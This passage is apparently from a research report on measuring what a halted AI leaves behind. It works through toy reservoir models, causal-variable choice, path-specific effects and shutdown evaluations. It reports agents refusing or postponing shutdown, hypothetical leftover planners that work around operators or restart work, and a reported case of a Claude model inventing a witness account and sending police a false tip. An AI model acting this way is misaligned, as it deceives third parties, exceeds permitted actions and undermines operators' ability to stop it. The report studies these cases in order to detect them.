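Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. The recoded valve is a small example, because the timer's V′ varies with the rain, as the controller's V does.

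Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to future work. Their conclusion is also stronger than some of their evidence. For instance, they claim only that, in some cases, two plausible lists of variables give opposite verdicts about the source of action. This shows that someone must choose the variables, but not that the choice is arbitrary. They don't settle how to choose a frame, but suggest that its usefulness for prediction or explanation might be a criterion.

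In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that agency would then depend on a perspective and not be an objective feature of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, and an observer who knew the rule could recover the input from the output. Class II systems transform information irreversibly by a fixed rule. Class III systems change their rule as a result of their past activity, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary for agency, though not sufficient.

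This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose the input and the output. With V as the output, the controller is in Class I, because you can work out the rain from its output, 2 − W. The timer isn't, because its output is always 1. With V′ as the output, the controller always produces 2 and the timer produces 1 + W, so the timer is in Class I and the controller isn't. The paper also classifies its own examples inconsistently, putting classic on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in Class II. The top class depends less on the choice of variables, because the planner's program revises its own rule however the valve is recorded.

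A property can depend on a frame without being subjective. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts. But physics has exact rules for converting between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Agency generally has no such rules or quantities, so Kagan and colleagues' objection has some merit. We do know the conversions for the reservoir, so two people who disagreed about whether the controller responds could use the equation V′ = V + W to see that they agreed about the water.

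### When the model of the world gets finer

An AI's model of the world may change while it runs. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines measuring an AI's impact by how far it moves atoms. If the AI later concludes that the world contains only quarks, this measure may return zero for everything. Counting affected variables fails in the opposite way, because in a detailed enough model every action affects everything. Yudkowsky warns that the AI might develop such a model only when it is too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

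He considers a measure of distance that would work in any model, whether it contains chess moves, atoms or quantum fields. In each model, the measure would have to give the familiar answer about moving objects. He remarks that even this first requirement is far from trivial, and the measure would still face the earlier problems with chaos and offsetting.

Shutdown freezes the AI's own model, but the operators' model may keep changing. Suppose they replace their simple model of the reservoir with one that tracks every molecule. Raindrops shake the ground under the timer, so some of the molecules in its gears move differently in wet weather. By the response test, the timer now responds to the rain. The operators could ignore responses too small to alter the valve's opening, but then they would be using V again. They need a way to locate the old variables in the new model. They need the same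 for any planner the AI left running, because the planner may adopt a new model of its own.

### Only variables that someone can set

A natural reply to the recoding is that V′ isn't a proper variable because nobody can set it by itself. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a medical example that Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used in 2004 to show how such problems arise. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A trial can lower total cholesterol by lowering either component, so setting total cholesterol is an ambiguous intervention, even in a perfectly randomised trial.

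Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. So an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and not for another. At the reservoir, do(T = 1) adds 1 to the water through either the channel or the valve. The level is W + 1 in both cases, so the intervention is well defined for that outcome. But if the valve draws on the fish pond, as in the earlier example, do(T = 1) may or may not drain the pond, so it is ambiguous for the fish.

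That would be a good reason to reject T in a model that includes the pond, but V′ passes the usual formal conditions. Dong uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y:

- It overrides the other causes of X.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It is statistically independent of any causes of Y that act by routes other than X.

A device could measure the rain and hold V′ at 2. In the model with V, this is not an ideal intervention on V, because the device depends on the rain, which also affects the level directly. In the model with V′, the rain affects the level only through V′, so the third condition doesn't apply to the rain and the device meets all three conditions. Each variable therefore passes the conditions in its own model. Dong notes that such definitions assume a suitable set of variables and include no procedure for checking whether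 a set is suitable.

A stricter version of the reply requires the action to be local. Spirtes considers this for his two particles, which are in different places. Someone can move one without touching the other, but changing C while D stays the same requires coordinated changes in both places at once, and no signal could travel between them fast enough. At the reservoir, this requirement favours V, because an operator can turn the valve without knowing anything about the rain but has to monitor the rain to hold V′ at 2 by hand.

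Spirtes does not think locality solves the general problem. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug usually don't know in advance which single variable, if any, they are setting. Many quantities also don't occupy separate places. IQ and an authoritarian personality are both properties of the same person, and inflation and GDP are properties of the same economy. The same problem arises for halted AIs that mostly influenced people, because the opinions of a town's residents and the differences between those opinions aren't located in separate parts of the town.

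Even at the reservoir, locality depends on the equipment. Suppose the valve has a ball float, like the one in a toilet cistern, that shuts off the water at a certain height. If no surge is coming, an operator who sets the float at 2 holds V′ at 2 with a single local action, but would have to tie up the float to hold V at 1. A dial for the target level on the fixed controller would have the same effect. So a device that an AI left behind can change which variables are easy to set, and an investigator checking whether the device responds to the rain would have to examine the pipe, not just the controls.

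### Agreement between coarse and fine models

A different reply allows many descriptions but requires them to agree. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* argues that an intervention on a high-level variable must translate into interventions on low-level variables that we can control. The theory of causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern helped to develop, makes this kind of requirement exact. A map assigns a high-level state to each low-level state. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if intervening in the low-level model and then applying the map gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention directly in the high-level model.

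The reservoir model with only L, W and Y passes this test, since every intervention on L or W gives the same level in both models. But as we saw earlier, the effect through the valve can't be expressed in this model. Causal abstraction guarantees that the effects computed in a coarse model are correct, but the model may still be too coarse to express the effect of interest.

The test works well for ambiguous interventions. A model that replaces R and V with T passes if it covers only the level, because every way of setting T to 1 leads to the same level. The model fails if we add the pond, because do(T = 1) then corresponds to interventions on R and V that have different results.

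The choice between V and V′ is harder. The models agree about all interventions on L and W, but do(V′ = 2) matches no intervention that sets V to a constant, and do(V = 1) matches none that sets V′ to a constant. If we also allow interventions that follow a rule, such as V = 2 − W, the models agree completely. In both cases the relation between the models is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to prefer V. A finer model with a variable for the angle of the valve's handle would give one, because V = 1 corresponds to one angle whereas V′ = 2 corresponds to different angles in different weather. But the verdict would then depend on including the handle in the finest model, which is the locality reply again.

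More detail isn't always better, either. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the detailed model of the actor-critic system described earlier, so the usual definition of an incentive, which assumes a single agent, doesn't apply. It does apply to a coarser model with one agent, where it correctly implies that the system has an incentive to influence its surroundings. If someone keeps all the detail but fails to mark the actor as an agent, the incentive seems to disappear.

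Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether a verdict keeps changing as a modeller adds variables one by one. If it does, a lawyer could fairly object to anyone who stopped at a particular model because it suited their case. If the verdict settles, there is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. They proposed this check for actual causation, but it could also apply to the response test. Adding the rain gauge, the pipe or the farmers' fields leaves the controller responsive in the model with V and unresponsive in the model with V′, so the two models give stable but opposite verdicts.

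We can't resolve this by putting V and V′ into one model with the rain. Halpern and Hitchcock exclude variables whose values are logically related, such as "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", because no intervention could make the second true and the first false. Similarly, no intervention could set V = 0, W = 0 and V′ = 2 together. The rule prevents a modeller from combining the two descriptions, but gives no reason to prefer either.

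### Starting without a list of variables

Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets start from a set of possible outcomes instead of a list of variables. Any way of sorting the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. Some of these variables serve as factors, and choosing one value for each factor always picks out exactly one outcome. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant and others later developed factored space models, which extend the idea to variables at different levels of detail.

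The reservoir can be modelled with four outcomes, in which the AI left either a timer or a controller and the weather is either dry or wet. The factors are the device and the rain. The histories of V and V′ each contain both factors, so the rain comes before both variables. If we consider only the outcomes with a controller, V's history contains only the rain and V′'s is empty. The two histories are swapped if we consider only the outcomes with a timer.

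This avoids some of the earlier problems. The same structure can contain V, V′ and the rain, although a causal graph couldn't contain all three. Once we have the factors, a variable's history doesn't depend on which other variables someone wrote down, so leaving the valve out of a report would not change the valve's history. But the recoding problem remains, because V and V′ are both legitimate variables with different histories, and somebody still has to decide which one to ask about.

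The factors can also be uncertain. Suppose an AI left timers at half of many reservoirs and controllers at the other half, and it rains half the time, independently of the device. Let M be 1 if a reservoir has a controller in dry weather or a timer in wet weather, and 0 otherwise. M is independent of the rain, so the rain and M could also be the factors, as though together they determined the device. If 80% of the reservoirs have controllers, this pair is ruled out, because M is 1 in 80% of dry cases but only 20% of wet ones. The device and M are still a possible pair if it rains half the time. If it rains only 30% of the time, they are ruled out too, because M is 1 for 70% of controllers but only 30% of timers. The factors can therefore sometimes be identified when the probabilities are uneven, but not when they are perfectly balanced.

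### Choosing variables by what people care about

The last option is to choose variables according to people's interests. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that represent things we are concerned with, to make clear how to measure and set each one, and to avoid logical relations between them. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a car accident for which an engineer blames the road, an educator blames poor driver training, and a psychologist blames the driver's recent break-up. Each answer can be correct because each person is asking about a different part of the same events.

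People downstream of the reservoir care about its level, which doesn't depend on the weather under the controller. For a farmer planning next year's crops, that may be all that matters. The operators want to know whether a machine is still reacting to events, so they need the valve's setting. Someone worried about the fish needs it too, because the controller drains the pond in dry weather even when the reservoir's level is steady. People with different interests need different variables, but once someone has stated their interest, the answer doesn't depend on their opinion.

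The disadvantage is that somebody has to list the interests. Yudkowsky warns that deciding which variables matter depends heavily on human values, and that a list of dangerous variables may omit something an AI later learns to affect. A list is less risky for an AI that has already halted, because investigators can extend it as they discover more and the AI can no longer search for gaps in it, although a planner it left running still could.

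Operators can also avoid much of the confusion by naming the variables in the verdict. Whether "the controller is steering" is true depends on the description, but "the valve's setting changes when the rain changes, and its rule stays the same when the valve reverses" is true under every description. Someone who prefers V′ can translate that sentence and will agree with it.

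## Can residual influence be measured in a real system?

A claim such as "the valve's setting changes when the rain changes" is easy to check when we know every function that describes the reservoir. Operators of a real reservoir would have only experiments and logs. They could use these to estimate some of the quantities from earlier sections, but no experiment could reveal others. The reservoir calculations below, and the application of each measure to a halted AI, are this report's own.

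The total effect is the easiest to estimate. Operators with many similar reservoirs could release a surge at a random half of them and compare the average levels of the two halves. An effect along selected paths is harder to estimate because it combines values from two situations, one with the change and one without. No reservoir is ever in both situations at once.

### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments are enough. Experiments identify an effect if all models that agree on the result of every possible experiment also agree on the effect. For a cause X, an outcome Y and a set of selected arrows, this fails if some other node R has all of the following:

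- a path from X to R that uses only selected arrows
- a path from R to Y that uses only selected arrows
- another path from R to Y that uses at least one unselected arrow.

If there is no such node and the random inputs are independent, experiments do identify the effect. (When Farquhar and colleagues restate this theorem, a stray "no" reverses it.)

Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness because along one route it takes the value it would have if X had changed, and along the other the value it would have if X hadn't. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and everything in the model except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use held at what it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting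 witness, because it must affect survival as if the patient took AZT and affect antibiotic use as if the patient didn't. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

The proof uses two models that no experiment can distinguish. Here they are as a story about a river. An AI may open a channel upstream, which raises the river on some days and lowers it on others. There are three equally common kinds of day:

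| Kind of day | Model 1, channel shut | Model 1, channel open | Model 2, channel shut | Model 2, channel open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | High | High | High |
| B | High | Low | High | Low |
| C | High | Low | Low | Low |

In both models, the river is high on two thirds of days when the channel is shut and on one third of days when it is open. Nobody can tell which kind of day it is, and the channel can't be both open and shut on the same day, so every experiment gives the same results in both models.

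Suppose the AI also left a gate that opens whenever the river is high. The valley floods if the river is high, the gate is open, or a separate stream overflows, which happens half the time. With the channel shut, the chance of a flood is 5/6 in both models. To find the channel's effect through the gate alone, we set the gate as it would be with the channel open, but leave the river as it is with the channel shut. In model 1, the river is always high with the channel open, shut, or both, so a flood is certain and the effect is 1/6. In model 2, the river is low in both situations on days of kind C, so the chance of a flood is still 5/6 and the effect is 0.

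We can sometimes calculate an effect despite a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues note that this is possible in linear models. It is also possible if we know one of the witness's two values for certain. In the earlier example of the surge and the operator's spillway, the water in the channel was a recanting witness, but we could still calculate the effect because we knew the channel would have been empty without the AI.

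Once a model covers several days, though, witnesses are hard to avoid. If a leftover controller measures the level, today's level affects tomorrow's in two ways, because the water stays in the reservoir and because the controller reacts to the level. Isolating the effect through the controller means separating the two, which makes today's level a witness. Farquhar and colleagues have the same problem with their training method, which uses path-specific effects. Experiments can identify these effects only within a single step, so the researchers compute them in simulation, where designers can make the assumptions that experiments can't verify.

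Avin and colleagues also prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which all the blocked arrows start at the cause itself. This suggests a practical check for operators, who can isolate the effect through a device if they can keep the device and remove everything else the AI did. This is easy in the one-day reservoir, because the surge and the valve are separate. It is impossible for the gate, because the AI influences the gate only through the same river that floods the valley.

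### Changing what an arrow carries

Some researchers replace path-specific effects with quantities that experiments can always measure. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that doesn't combine values from incompatible situations and whose claims can be tested in future randomised trials. It splits a cause into parts that act along different paths, then varies one part at a time. For example, a nicotine-free cigarette separates nicotine from smoke. The theory is closely related to the older definition except where there is a recanting witness.

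VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014), in *Effect Decomposition in the Presence of an Exposure-Induced Mediator-Outcome Confounder*, instead use random draws. For the river, we would no longer set the gate by what the river would have done that day. We would open it at random, on one third of days to imitate an open channel and on two thirds to imitate a shut one. The chance that the valley stays dry is then

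1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9 for the open channel, and 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18 for the shut one.

So the effect through the gate is a decrease of 1/18 in the chance of a flood. Both models give this answer, but it matches neither of the original effects, which were an increase of 1/6 and no change. It describes what would happen if the gate opened less often, regardless of the river. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-Specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, similarly intervene on the information that passes along a path, and the effects they define are identifiable even when there is a recanting witness.

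Random draws are a poor substitute if we care about steering, because they don't match the valve to the weather as the controller does. The fixed controller opens the valve by 2 on dry days, which are half of all days. If we opened it by 2 on a random half of days instead, the level would still average 2, but it would be 0 or 4 half the time.

### Influence in bits

Random draws can also be used to measure influence. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) defines the strength of an arrow in a causal graph by cutting the arrow and feeding the cut end an independent random draw from the same distribution as before. The strength is how much the original distribution differs from the new one, measured by relative entropy.

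The strength of an arrow in effect quantifies the response test. With the fixed controller, the rain and the valve originally have two equally likely combinations, dry with an opening of 2 and wet with an opening of 0. Cutting the arrow from the rain to the valve makes all four combinations equally likely. This halves the probability of each combination that really occurs, from 1/2 to 1/4, so the strength is log₂(2) = 1 bit. For the timer, the strength is 0 because the valve's setting is the same before and after the cut. It is also 0 for the timer set by a perfect forecast, because no arrow runs from the rain to its valve.

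Another approach measures how much information the AI's action gives about the later level. Suppose we choose at random, with equal probability, whether the AI leaves nothing or a surge. The level is 0 or 2 in one case and 1 or 3 in the other, so the gauge reading reveals which we chose, and the action gives 1 bit of information about the level.

Now replace the surge with the planner. The level is 0 or 2 if the AI left nothing and always 2 if it left the planner. Overall, it is 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Given the choice, the remaining uncertainty averages half a bit, because the level is a coin flip in one case and certain in the other. The information is therefore

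0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

| What the AI left, compared with nothing | From the AI's choice to the level | From the rain to the valve |
|---|---|---|
| A surge | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A timer | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A fixed controller | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| A planner | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |

In the middle column, the planner's influence is less than a third of the surge's, although the planner is the only one of the four that could work around the operators. It scores low because a level of 2 also occurs naturally on wet days. An investigator who ranked the leftovers by this number would look at the planner last.

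But the ranking depends on which alternatives the AI chooses between. If it chooses between planners that aim for 2 and 4, the gauge reading always shows which one it chose, so the choice carries 1 bit. If it chooses between no surge and a surge of 2, a reading of 2 is possible either way, so the choice carries only half a bit. Steering keeps the weather from obscuring the AI's choice. A measure of this kind can therefore detect steering, but only if we vary the target, not just whether the device is there.

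Empowerment is the largest amount of information that any mix of choices could carry. For the choice between nothing and the planner, it is 0.32 bits, hardly more than 0.31. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure information from an agent's actions in one interval of time to its observations in another. They define plasticity as information in the opposite direction, from observations to actions. The intervals seem well suited to shutdown, since one could end before the halt and the other begin after it. But a halted agent observes nothing, so we would have to use the operators' gauge readings instead.

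The two columns also differ in how hard they are to measure. After a shutdown, operators can divert the rain on randomly chosen days and record what the valve does, so one reservoir provides a new trial every day. To estimate the middle column, they would need to repeat the AI's choice many times. They could do that with a saved copy of the AI in a simulator, but at the real reservoir the AI made its choice only once.

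### Measurements on simulated agents

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) simulated two agents in a small grid world. A reward lies behind a door that may be open or closed, and the agent needs a key to open it when it is closed. Agent A had trained with both open and closed doors. Agent B had trained only with closed doors and always collected the key. The researchers used the simulator to measure how much the door's state (D) affects the reward (R) through the agent's decision to collect the key (K).

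They estimated each link with interventions and chained the results:

f(d) = Σₖ P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d)).

Agent A took the key 99.8% of the time when the door was closed and 51.3% when it was opened. Forcing it to take the key gave a 97.9% chance of the reward, and forcing it not to gave 49.7%. So f is 0.978 for a closed door and 0.744 for an open one, a difference of 0.234. For agent B, which took the key almost every time, the difference was 0.001.

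There is no recanting witness here, because the key has only one path to the reward. But 0.234 isn't quite a path-specific effect with a fixed baseline, because the chances of reward after forcing the key are averages over open and closed doors. Agent A's effect should be close to 0 if the door stays open, since the key then hardly matters, and nearly 0.5 if it stays closed. The formula roughly averages these two effects, much as random draws would.

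Later work has also mostly used simulators, including the sepsis experiments of Triantafyllou and colleagues. Researchers can rewind a simulator and branch from any moment, which is impossible with a real town or river.

Two other experiments by Déletang and colleagues apply more directly to what an AI leaves behind after shutdown. In one, an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and must turn left or right at the end, depending on the cue. An agent without internal memory turned the correct way nearly every time by keeping to one wall, so that its position served as its memory. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end at most 11% of the time, while an agent with internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. A program left behind by an AI could likewise depend on something outside itself, such as a mark on a gauge, and inspecting the program's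 code would not reveal that dependence.

In the other experiment, two agents move at the same moment, and one mostly copies the other, the leader. From observation alone, each agent is equally likely to be the leader. The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. If the blue agent stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 82%. Operators who found two leftover programs with matching actions would likewise be unable to tell from logs of those actions alone which one was leading.

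### What shutdown evaluations record

Current tests of shutdown mostly measure whether an agent agrees to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) take a recorded session of an agent working on a task, cut it off, insert a shutdown request and record the model's reply. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for the request's signature to be checked. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

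The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers). The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. In most of the failures on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the model just issued another task command.

None of these numbers measures what remains after shutdown. A reply that accepts the shutdown counts as a stop, regardless of what the agent started earlier. On the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues show the models a history without executing any task commands, so there is no environment where anything could keep running. The agent recorded in that history may also have been a different model from the one being tested. This design is sensible for comparing how models respond to the same request, but it can't attribute any remaining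 effects to the model that replied.

The scoring could even penalise a model for trying to leave things in order. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". This counts as non-compliance, which is correct if the test is meant to measure obedience. But an evaluation of residual influence would also need to check whether an immediate stop leaves a half-finished change that breaks something. The nearest existing tests are probably those of Zhu and Wang, who checked whether scheduled effects still occurred after they revoked an agent's authority.

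Someone could extend ShutdownMod to cover what remains, since testers can copy a software environment in a way that they can't copy a reservoir:

1. Run the agent for real until the stop request, then halt it and leave its environment running for, say, a day. Do the same with an environment in which no agent ever ran, using the same inputs and random seeds. The differences are the total effect.
2. In further copies, delete a file or change the incoming data, and see which leftover processes change their output. This is the response test.
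3. In others, change what those outputs do, for example by redirecting them to a different server, and give the processes time to adjust. This is the adaptation test.

This would detect an agent that accepts a shutdown after scheduling a program to restart its work, but it would miss any influence that takes more than a day to have an effect or that depends on a real person.

### A false tip to the police

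A case from 2026 shows how far the available evidence is from such an experiment. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases of its Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites. In one, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report, the instructions forbade destructive submissions but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

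The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay unacceptable.

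The agent here is the single test run, because nobody shut down Claude Haiku 4.5 as a product. The run's residual influence is whatever the tip caused after the run ended. If the baseline is the same run without the submission, the total effect for the first 72 days was small, perhaps just a database record and an email in a spam folder. It grew when Anthropic's discovery of the tip led to a police search, a public report and news coverage. Measured by total effect, the run's influence was therefore greater in October than in July.

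Looking at each causal path separately lets us distinguish the harm that people feared from the publicity. The feared harm would have run from the tip through a detective to the investigation, and the effect along that path was apparently zero because no detective received the tip. The stored tip is technically a recanting witness, since it could influence the police both through the normal process and through the October search. This causes no problem here because we know that there would have been no tip without the submission.

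The effect that occurred differs from the risk, though. Anthropic says the cases of this kind it has found had minimal real-world impact. That may well be true, but one tip that went to spam doesn't show how often such a tip would reach a detective. The police could estimate this by submitting invented tips with different wording to a copy of their system, and Anthropic could run the model repeatedly on a copy of the page to see how often it submits a tip. Multiplying the two rates would give a rough probability that a run results in a tip reaching a detective, provided the filter tests used the kinds of tips the model actually writes.

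The response test would almost certainly find no steering, because the tip was fixed text that would have stayed the same even if the police had solved the case in August. It was an effect in motion, and the spam filter stopped it under the filter's own rule. If a detective had read the tip, they would have adapted to what the run left behind, but in pursuit of their own goal of solving the murder. To rule out steering by anything else the run left behind, investigators would need a complete list of its network requests and any programs it started.

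They would also need records from both organisations, because Anthropic's logs contained the submission but not what happened to it, and the police had the tip but didn't know an AI had written it. The access history of the police database would show whether anyone opened the record before October, which matters more for the dangerous path than anything in Anthropic's logs.

Finding the right log can be a large task. For a separate set of incidents, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search that covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of others in which the AI had internet access, including one that contained another incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Such a search can find what an AI did, but someone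 still has to go to the website, the server or the police department to learn what happened next.
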